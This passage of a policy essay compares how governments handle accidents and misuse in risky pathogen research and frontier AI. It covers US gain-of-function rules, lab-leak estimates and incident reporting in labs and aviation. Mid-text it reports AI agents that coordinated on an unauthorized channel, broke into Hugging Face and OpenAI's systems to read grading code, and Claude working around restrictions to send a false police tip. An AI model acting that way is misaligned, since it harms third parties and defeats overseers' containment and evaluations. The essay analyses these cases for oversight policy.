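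An authority that had to establish the cause of the COVID-19 pandemic before acting would still be unable to act. An accident, an attack and a natural infection can all first appear as a hospital patient with the same illness, and the evidence needed to tell them apart may never become available.

### The merged policy of 2024 and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House combined the dual-use rules and the pandemic-pathogen framework into a single policy. Category 1 covered dual-use research and now included work with any select agent. Category 2 covered pathogens that experiments had made more capable of causing a pandemic. The ferret studies would probably have been in Category 2, which required review by the university, the funding agency and the agency's parent department, if it had one.

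The policy pleased people who had disagreed for years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter controls, gave it an A minus but complained that the public would still learn little about the research under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described a commentary that praised the policy's strong oversight but identified gaps, including privately funded research and computational tools such as AI.

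The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop useful, fairly safe work, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. NIH began terminating or suspending projects that summer. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on it, called the delay "very disappointing" in an interview with Reason (2025).

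### The July 2026 policy

The replacement arrived almost eleven months late. In the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House released on 28 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for work on a biological agent if the work aims at any of seven outcomes, produces one or runs a substantial risk of producing one, and if the result could seriously harm society:

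- making the agent more harmful
- weakening people's or animals' immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, easier to transmit or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

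The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Repeating the ferret experiment would fall under the fourth outcome and probably the fifth.

Under this definition, officials don't need to know whether a disaster would be an accident or an attack. It covers scientists who try to make a virus more transmissible, even if they fail, and those who do so unintentionally. The policy defines biosafety and biosecurity separately but doesn't use the difference to decide which experiments may go ahead. It also abandons the list of agents, so it can cover a newly discovered virus at once.

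The government can still fund research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes, after review by a new independent body. Suppose a virologist wants to study how a bat virus adapts to human cells. She and a committee at her university first analyse the risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, she and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work from producing a prohibited result. The independent body normally has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency then decides. If the virus unexpectedly becomes more dangerous in the way the policy prohibits, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report it, she could lose eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

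The review body must include experts in biosafety, biosecurity, medicine, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, among other fields, and must publish its members' names. Each year it can audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists have declared that the rules don't apply. The audits address a weakness of the 2017 framework, under which the department saw only the projects its own agencies chose to refer.

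Accidents and misuse thus share a single review, but the safeguards still focus more on misuse. The policy's examples include cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, controls on transferring technology, and warnings to journals before scientists submit a paper. They don't mention leaking air filters, though the policy also requires proper staff training, and existing biosafety rules still apply.

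### Computer models and disputed wording

The policy exempts research done entirely on computers unless it involves a country, institution or person that the US government has listed as a concern. A scientist may therefore use AI to design a more transmissible virus, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects, but the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

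The exemption makes sense if the main danger is an accident, because nobody can catch a virus from a computer file. It makes less sense for misuse, because a thief could copy the file and make the virus elsewhere, and dangerous information can cause serious harm according to the policy itself. The exception for foreign entities of concern reflects this risk, but only for people the government already distrusts. A rule can therefore apply regardless of intent and still be designed around one kind of risk.

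In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

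In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that agencies could implement the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. She also pointed out that scientists can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026, a Chinese translation of Reardon's article).

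Gronvall's objection applies to any rule based on outcomes. To address it, the policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely, though two experts could still disagree about a particular virus. The policy is also ambiguous about benefits. Its opening paragraph says that some research should not happen in any circumstance, but a footnote to the definition says that reviewers should weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and treatments.

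The funding prohibition has been official policy since July 2026, but the full system doesn't have to be in place until January 2027, when universities must have their review committees ready. Agencies had 90 days to create the independent body and 120 days to publish detailed guidance. Both deadlines had passed by early December, but it remains unclear whether the agencies met them. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements. In early September, its website still described them as paused.

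The table shows what each policy would have meant for the ferret experiment.

| Policy | Treatment of the ferret experiment | Risk behind the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publication review, 2011–12 | Leave out key details; later, publish in full | Misuse |
| Dual-use policy, 2012 | Plan to limit misuse of the results | Misuse |
| Funding pause, 2014 | No new federal money | Mainly accidents |
| Review framework, 2017 | Departmental review before funding | Both |
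| Merged policy, 2024 | Review by the university, funder and department | Both |
| Policy of July 2026 | No federal money if the result could seriously harm society | Both |

### Estimating the chance of a leak

The 2014 pause gave scientists a reason to estimate how likely an accidental pandemic was. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, published the best-known estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). In simplified form, the expected number of deaths from one laboratory working for one year is

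*E* = *p* × *q* × *D*

where *p* is the chance that a worker becomes infected, *q* is the chance that the infection then spreads widely, and *D* is the number of deaths in the resulting pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated *p* at roughly 0.2% per laboratory-year, based on records of four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at US laboratories working with select agents at biosafety level 3. They took *q* to be between 5% and 60%. Multiplying *p* by *q* gives a pandemic risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. The worst case for *D* was about 1.4 billion deaths, if a virus infected a third of the world's population at the time and killed 60% of those infected. The expected toll was between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

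An expected toll of 2,000 is a yearly average. In almost every year nobody would die, and very occasionally millions would. The wide range comes mainly from uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be, but the infection rate is uncertain too. It is based on only four infections, none of which involved influenza, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that the general record didn't apply to his laboratory. His staff worked under stricter containment, had flu vaccinations and could take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine after an exposure. Allowing for these precautions, he estimated that such work would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years, millions of times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply.

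Fouchier knew his laboratory far better than his critics did, and a rate from ordinary laboratories probably exaggerates the risk in a very careful one. But such a small estimate depends on the precautions failing independently, and it is much harder for a laboratory to discover what would make several fail together than to count them. Suppose a laboratory starts with a 0.2% annual chance of infection and has five further precautions, each of which cuts the risk by 90%. The chance of a serious escape falls to one in 50 million. If a worker hides a needle injury, and this defeats three of the precautions at once, the chance in that case is one in 50,000.

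Both sides also had a stake in the answer. Fouchier was defending his own research, while Lipsitch and Inglesby were arguing for a moratorium. Better accident records would narrow the disagreement, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects these records and that some incidents are never reported outside the institution where they happened.

### Why attacks had no comparable estimate

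In its 2016 assessment, Gryphon Scientific modelled accidents as chains of events such as spills, torn gloves and equipment failures, then simulated whether an infected worker would start an outbreak. Where there were no good data on human error in biology, it used rates from other industries. Even so, it mostly reported how much riskier a modified virus would be than a natural one, because it was less confident in its estimates of the absolute chance of a pandemic.

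For attacks, Gryphon examined past cases and the ways a thief or an insider might obtain a virus. It could assess the consequences of a theft with much the same outbreak models, but it had no sound way to calculate how often people would try. Instead, it considered how often attacks would have to succeed to be as dangerous as accidents.

Suppose accidents give each laboratory a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, and a thief who releases a stolen virus has a 50% chance of starting one. Such thefts would then be as dangerous as accidents if they happened once in every 5,000 laboratory-years, or once every 500 years with ten laboratories doing the research. The historical record is too short to show whether the true rate is higher or lower.

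The gap in the estimates therefore comes from one missing number, the rate of attempted attacks, which is hard to estimate because there are few known cases and attackers adapt.

This gives some support to a joint body, where accident experts could calculate how frequent attacks would need to be and intelligence experts could judge whether that frequency was plausible. But if the body insisted on a precise probability for both accidents and attacks, it would probably give more attention to accidents, simply because it had a number for them.

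AI developers can put copies of an agent in the same situation thousands of times and count how often it breaks the rules. Nobody can run repeated trials like this on a laboratory worker who might steal a virus. But the count is a good guide to future behavior only if the tests resemble the agent's real work and each trial is independent of the others. Independence can fail when agents communicate with each other, as they did in the largest AI incident of 2026.

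### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorized, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers.

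The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, five of them built on work by others to run commands on the company's research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*.

No human is known to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was an accident by the usual definition of accident risk. But Hugging Face faced an intrusion by hundreds of coordinated attackers. Its security staff would have had to find the weakness, cut off the intruders' access and work out what they had taken, just as they would after an attack by a criminal gang.

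The categories from Google DeepMind's paper don't settle the matter either. The agents' behavior was misalignment if they knew OpenAI didn't want it, and the unsanctioned message board suggests some of them might have known. But a cybersecurity evaluation measures the ability to get past computer defenses, so some agents may have treated Hugging Face as part of the exercise, which would make their behavior closer to a mistake. The 700 agents could therefore fall into more than one category.

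The closest biological comparison is probably a leak from a gain-of-function laboratory, since OpenAI was deliberately studying a dangerous ability and the containment failed. As with the ferret virus, the testers' good intentions don't make the ability less dangerous. But the virus would have escaped through error or bad luck, while the agents found their own way out. Preventing a repeat therefore requires focusing on containment, as a laboratory does, and assuming that something is looking for gaps, as a security team does.

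Unlike investigators of human crimes, METR could study the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, though that reasoning can be an incomplete or misleading account of why an agent acted. Because the agents were collaborating, the figure of 700 out of 1,200 doesn't mean that an agent working alone would have had a 58% chance of acting the same way.

A private organisation with no power to penalise anyone carried out the investigation that did most to establish the agents' motive. The best-known government response came four months after the break-in, when California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, had already subpoenaed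 OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas are part of a broader investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer-protection violations.

Neither California nor the commission had to first decide whether the break-in was an accident or an attack, because a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm it didn't intend. Criminal law fits less well, because the main federal law against hacking applies to people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. An OpenAI employee who had sent the agents to Hugging Face would have been an obvious suspect, but without such a person, prosecutors might have nobody to charge for a serious intrusion.

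Specialised AI laws also avoid part of the problem by describing conduct. California's SB 53 mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes the break-in. But most incidents count under its reporting rules only if someone is hurt, so an official might easily describe what the agents did but struggle to decide whether OpenAI had to report it.

### Unintended actions on real websites

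On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody at the company intended, during both evaluations and ordinary internal work. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

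In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, and The Business Times (October 2026), in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*.

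If a person had knowingly sent the same tip, it might have been a crime. As an unintended action by an AI system, it was an accident, but it differs somewhat from a power grid agent overloading a line because it lacks information. An agent that works around a restriction has at least encountered a sign that it should stop. It is hard to tell from the action alone whether the agent understood that sign as a prohibition or as an ordinary technical obstacle, like a broken link, and therefore whether the action was a mistake or misalignment.

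The incidents in Anthropic's report were less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, and there is no indication that the agents were coordinating. But the incidents would raise the same problem for separate offices. An accident office could reasonably claim them because no human meant any harm, and a security office could claim them because a system had got around restrictions on real government websites. The Philadelphia police needed to know the tip was false, so that no detective wasted time on it, well before anyone could explain why Claude had sent it.

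### When the answer arrives

These cases are unusual, which is a fair point in favor of sorting by intent. A technician who pricks a finger has almost certainly had an accident, and a criminal who asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent email is plainly misusing it. Most incidents are probably like this, and an office could sort them within minutes. But intent is likely to be unclear in the large and unfamiliar cases, for which governments most want a prepared response.

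Intent also becomes easier to establish over time, so its usefulness depends on the decision being made. Before an experiment, reviewers can ask what it might produce, but they can infer little from the researcher's good intentions about whether someone will later steal or spill it. Defenders need to stop an intrusion in progress whoever started it, and this is the part of Ngo's argument that the Hugging Face case best supports. Afterwards, motive can change the remedy. Because the agents seem to have been trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them, the company has reason to examine how it trains and evaluates its models, including those that took no part.

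METR's findings came out in August, the month after the attack. An office that had to know the motive before acting would have missed the period when Hugging Face most needed help.

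## Do security rules discourage accident reporting?

Any office that oversees a dangerous technology depends on people telling it when something goes wrong. Supporters of separate institutions fear that people will keep quiet if the same office also looks for criminals. The US select agent programme offers a partial test because it has collected reports of both accidents and thefts since 2003, under laws Congress passed to prevent bioterrorism.

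### An infection at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that can cause months of fever, while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne germs. The university should have told the CDC immediately but didn't until April 2007, a year after confirming the illness, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. Two months after the infection, a second incident exposed three workers to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the university didn't report that either. The public learned of both from the Sunshine Project, a non-profit that obtained documents through public-records requests.

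University officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses. That might explain their silence about the Q fever exposures, but not about the *Brucella* infection, which was a confirmed illness. According to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), the university later acknowledged that the worker had no authorisation to handle *Brucella* and that the laboratory had no clearance for the experiments. A prompt, honest report would have revealed both violations, so officials had something to lose by reporting the infection, though this doesn't prove that they hid it for that reason.

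On 30 June 2007 the CDC ordered the laboratory to stop all work with select agents, the broadest such order it had ever issued. It then sent 18 investigators, who found both safety and security problems. The animal chamber opened directly into the laboratory, three vials were missing, and unapproved people had gained access to select agents at least seven times.

Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty for select agent violations, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could have sought up to $500,000 for each of more than a dozen violations. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a record of such settlements, mainly lists allegations of missing approvals and poor supervision. Edward Hammond, who had directed the Sunshine Project, doubted that the fine would deter other institutions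 and thought bad publicity was the heavier penalty.

Penalties can discourage reporting. Suppose reporting an accident would reveal a violation and cost a laboratory $200,000, while hiding it would cost $1 million if anyone found out. A manager who cares only about money will report the accident if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Regulators can encourage reporting by reducing the penalty for violations that laboratories report, increasing the penalty for hiding accidents or making discovery more likely.

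The manager also has to know what to report. GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, testimony to Congress after the Texas A&M case, called for regulators to remove barriers to reporting and clarify what counts as an exposure. That October, Richard Besser, a senior CDC official, acknowledged that a laboratory might fail to report an infection and regulators might miss it, according to Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation's High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007).

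### The CDC's own accidents

In June 2014, scientists at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria, wrongly believed the treatment had killed them all, and sent the material to other CDC laboratories with weaker containment. Dozens of employees might have inhaled spores, though none became ill. Nobody knew about the accident, so nobody could have reported it, until about a week later, when a colleague noticed bacteria growing on a plate left in an incubator.

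A flu accident earlier that year is a better test of reporting. A CDC laboratory contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu with the much deadlier H5N1 virus and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory. In late May, after chickens died unexpectedly, scientists there told the CDC laboratory about the contamination. The CDC's leaders didn't find out until early July, about six weeks later. The agency's inquiry attributed the delay partly to poor judgement and partly to staff who thought they didn't have to report a virus that had stayed inside suitable laboratories.

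Both laboratories belonged to agencies that run the select agent programme, so they should have understood its rules better than most. Embarrassment may have contributed to the delay, but the case is better evidence that confusion delays reporting than that fear does. A separate accident office with equally unclear rules might have learned about the virus just as late.

### Releases, losses and thefts

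In 2024, laboratories reported 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts to the Federal Select Agent Program. A release exposes someone at work to an agent or lets one escape primary containment, as when a technician spills a culture outside a safety cabinet. A loss is a failure to account for an agent. None of the releases caused an illness or spread beyond a laboratory.

Only 83 of the release reports came from the programme's 230 registered organisations. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories where staff open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and later learn that it contains a select agent. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment.

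Reporting rarely led to serious penalties that year. The programme suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one organisation for possible fines, over its inventory and records. Two others were following voluntary plans to correct their problems. Snyder and colleagues see the programme becoming more collaborative, though they think US laboratories still have few ways to discuss a problem without risking punishment. A manager who has had an ordinary spill should find these figures reassuring, but we can't tell from them how many managers kept quiet.

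A missing vial has more serious consequences because the programme tells the FBI about every loss. Of the nine losses in 2024, eight were record-keeping problems, such as staff using up or destroying an agent without updating the inventory, and in the ninth the laboratory found the missing material. A manager who suspects a counting error therefore has a reason to spend another day searching before reporting a loss. This is the clearest way the programme's security role could delay an accident report, although the rule also ensures that the FBI hears quickly about a real theft.

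The public learns little about individual accidents. The 2002 bioterrorism law requires yearly figures for Congress, and the activist group Judicial Watch used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain one set, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). But the law prohibits federal agencies from disclosing individual notifications of thefts, losses and releases in response to such requests. The programme's annual report gives examples of what causes releases but doesn't count how many releases each cause accounts for, so a biosafety officer can't use it to find out whether needle injuries are becoming more common.

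### Canada's reports

Canada's merged regulator publishes much more about causes. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analysed 185 incident reports and counted 71 confirmed exposures, which affected 132 people and led to one confirmed and two suspected infections. Human factors, such as lapses of concentration and shortcuts, contributed to 62% of the exposures. Common problems included handling cultures on an open bench and working without a mask or eye protection.

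Canadian laboratories took a median of five days to report a confirmed exposure, the shortest delay since 2020. Of the 75 known pathogens and toxins involved in the accidents they reported, 18 were on the security-sensitive list, which covers those that Canada guards most closely. In earlier years, laboratories also reported many events that hurt nobody. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) covers 928 reports from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures and 355 incidents that were found not to have exposed anyone.

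Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) guards against bioterrorism, but it also gives some protection to people who report incidents. Prosecutors can't use a required report of a release, an infection or a missing pathogen against the person who made it, unless that person knowingly gave false information or showed "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's safety. The protection covers only criminal proceedings, so the regulator could still restrict a laboratory's licence.

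Tran and colleagues acknowledge that some laboratories may not report their accidents, and that nobody can estimate how many. The rate of confirmed exposures rose from 61.5 per 1,000 licences in 2023 to 67.5 in 2024. The regulator had been teaching laboratories how to report, so better reporting may explain part of the increase.

Comparing this rate with the American one would be misleading. Registered US organisations made 83 release reports in 2024, or about 361 per 1,000 organisations, more than five times the Canadian rate. But most of these US organisations work with dangerous agents at high containment, while most Canadian licences are for Risk Group 2. The two countries also count different events.

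| | US select agent programme | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms covered | Listed agents and toxins | Human pathogens in Risk Group 2 or above, and regulated toxins |
| Who reports | Registered organisations, and others that find a listed agent in a sample | Licensed facilities |
| Event counted | Workplace exposure, or release past primary containment | Exposure that officials confirm after a follow-up |
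| Accidents with patients' original samples | Included | Excluded |
| Events with little or no risk of exposure | Included: 42 of the 273 releases | Counted separately |
| Total for 2024 | 273 releases | 71 confirmed exposures |

Neither rate accounts for how many people worked in the laboratories or for how long. Canada's record shows that a merged regulator can obtain useful accident reports, but it doesn't show that a merged regulator obtains more than a separate one would.

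### How pilots report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed it. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports in 1976.

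A pilot who misreads an instruction and flies too high can send NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. An analyst may phone her for details. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip to her and removes anything else that identifies her. It warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and adds anonymous reports to a public database that other pilots can search.

If the FAA learns of a reported mistake from another source, it can still record a violation. But it won't normally fine the person who reported it or suspend their licence if they filed the report with NASA within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and have had no violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities without removing the names.

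Pilots therefore have a reason to report even when they fear that someone has already noticed. US biological laboratories had no equivalent in 2010, when GAO's *Design and Implementation Considerations for Safety Reporting Systems* noted that no safety reporting system covered all of them. GAO recommended that if Congress created one, it consider making reporting voluntary and strongly protecting people who report.

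### NIH's draft rules

NIH's draft biosafety policy would combine mandatory public reports with a confidential channel. Institutions would have 24 hours to tell NIH about a confirmed or possible laboratory infection, a release that might endanger the community, or any incident at the two highest biosafety levels. A full report would be due within 30 days. At the two highest levels, institutions would have to report equipment failures even when the backup worked, as well as inventory and security problems that could affect public health.

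According to NIH, the current Guidelines require some exposures to be reported immediately and other significant problems within 30 days, but the public has to request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the draft, institutions would post every incident report on their websites, including reports of minor incidents that they don't have to send to NIH. They could redact some details but would have to keep the reports online for at least five years.

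The draft would also create a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, an independent, federally funded organisation that would study incidents and near misses. Institutions could report to it voluntarily and confidentially, and the centre would remove identifying details. NIH could not use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

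This proposal borrows much from aviation, where pilots file their own reports, but it would have the institution report instead. A technician who feared her own supervisor would therefore gain little from it. The confidential channel would also be less useful at the highest biosafety levels, where institutions would already have to report many near misses to NIH and publish them.

ABSA International (2026), the biosafety association that grew out of the Fort Detrick meetings, wrote to NIH in March, before the draft appeared. It supported learning from incidents, but argued that reporting minimal-risk exposures to NIH was burdensome and might add little. One member wanted NIH to find out whether institutions were under-reporting, but did not want a law like Canada's.

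### Reporting AI incidents

California's SB 53 makes AI incident reports confidential by exempting them from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the state's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries. The law protects certain employees from retaliation if they raise concerns, but it has no clause like Canada's limiting how a developer's report can be used against the developer. The FRONTIER Act would also have developers report confidentially. Confidentiality protects a company from bad publicity, but the government that receives the report can still penalise the company.

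Security laws can protect companies that report incidents. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure exempts companies' required reports from public-records requests. It also generally prevents governments from penalising a company based on information they obtained only from its report. Congress wanted companies to report attacks quickly so that the government could warn others. An AI law could offer similar protection to a developer that reported that its model weights had been stolen or that it had lost control of a model, while still allowing penalties for recklessness or for hiding an incident.

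California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in and the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas may have made developers more cautious. A company's lawyers might advise it to write as little as possible about its next incident. OpenAI would have struggled to hide an attack on another company's platform, but a developer could more easily hide a model's misbehavior if it happened entirely on the developer's own computers.

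Regulators could check for unreported incidents more easily in AI than in biology, because AI agents usually leave logs, while a needle injury that a technician keeps secret may leave no record. Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of a developer's logs and finds 20 incidents that the developer was legally required to report, but only 15 were reported. The developer is probably failing to report about a quarter of such incidents, although with so small a sample the true share could be much higher or lower.

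### The cryptography findings

In early December 2026 the US government disagreed with OpenAI and Anthropic over how to handle weaknesses in cryptography that the companies had found and reported. The National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg (December 2026) summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

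The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If someone hostile finds the same weakness, secrecy will have protected only the systems whose engineers were told in time to repair them.

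Secrecy is easier to justify here than after most accidents, because details of an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker. The companies also told the government even though secrecy was likely, so the case doesn't suggest that secrecy discourages reporting. The request to pause might discourage reporting in future, because a company that expects a report to interrupt its research has a reason to finish the work first.

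### Punishment, secrecy or merger

Punishment is the most likely of the three to make people hide accidents. Pilots distrusted the FAA because it could suspend their licences, and Texas A&M had violations that a report would have exposed. The evidence is limited because nobody has compared similar laboratories under different reporting rules. Confusion about what to report may matter as much as punishment, as it seems to have in the CDC's flu accident.

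Secrecy does more obvious harm to learning than to reporting, because other laboratories can't correct a mistake they never hear about. It could either increase or reduce reporting. Publicity makes hidden accidents easier to discover, as the Sunshine Project showed, but it also makes reporting more costly. In the earlier example, if bad publicity raised the cost of a report from $200,000 to $500,000, the manager would report only if the chance of discovery was above 50%. NIH's plan to publish every incident report could therefore discourage some reports unless the chance of discovery also rises.

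Canada's experience suggests that a merged regulator doesn't have to discourage people from reporting accidents. A merger can still do harm if it means that innocent mistakes are automatically referred to criminal investigators, as they are under the US rule on missing vials. A protected reporting unit could reduce that problem, whether it was inside a single authority or, like NASA's, outside the regulator. A separate accident office would not be enough by itself, because engineers would still have a good reason to keep quiet if the office could fine them for the mistakes they reported.

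## What security rules cost, and whether they crowd out accident prevention

Security rules take time and money that a laboratory might otherwise spend on research or on preventing accidents. This burden is hard to measure because, after the anthrax letters, the United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens and greatly increased its spending on research into them at about the same time.

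### Papers per million dollars

In 2010 a Carnegie Mellon University team led by Elizabeth Casman (Dias et al.) studied research published on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, both select agents, before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. They counted the papers on each and compared the totals with US research funding. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't a select agent. The table starts from the averages in CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010).

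| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by | The same, relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | 1 |

An anthrax paper thus cost about $59,000 before 2002 and $333,000 afterwards. *Klebsiella* papers also became about 50% more expensive, for reasons unrelated to the select agent rules. If those reasons affected all three organisms equally, dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure removes their effect and leaves the increases in the last column.

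That is a big assumption. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't match funding to particular papers. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, points out that they also didn't consider what kind of research the money paid for. Animal studies in high-containment laboratories are expensive, and the price of the animals had risen. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their own salaries from grants. Morse works for the CDC and helped design the original select agent rules, so he has some stake in defending them, but his objections are reasonable. *Klebsiella* is a poor control for the cost of high containment because most work on it doesn't require high containment.

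A sudden increase in funding can also make research look inefficient at first, because laboratories have to hire staff and buy equipment before they can publish. This may help explain why costs rose so much more for anthrax than for Ebola, although both were under the same rules. Another possible explanation is that Ebola laboratories already had strict security, so the rules required fewer changes there. The rules probably made research more expensive, but the ratio of papers to dollars can't show by how much.

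By other measures, the field grew. Scientists published more anthrax and Ebola papers each year, and more institutions took part, although Dias and colleagues had expected a few large laboratories to dominate. New researchers entered the field but many soon left, which didn't happen in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed subjects after finishing their degrees.

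American scientists also wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign colleagues. But the decline was in research that didn't involve live, dangerous bacteria. The rules affected that research least, so something else probably caused the decline.

### Lost collections and paused projects

Some laboratories destroyed their microbes when the new rules arrived. KUNC's *Curbs on pathogens pose dilemma for scientists* (2011) reports that Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall surveyed microbiologists across the country and documented 13 such cases, involving viruses, bacteria and fungi. Imperiale warned that the survey couldn't show how common this was and might have missed many cases. Old samples can become useful unexpectedly, as stored flu viruses did when researchers studied the 2009 pandemic strain. Morse replied that the select agent programme worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections,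 and that others may have disappeared earlier because nobody would pay to maintain them.

About 40% of the select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. But in a later survey that Morse cites, 93% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

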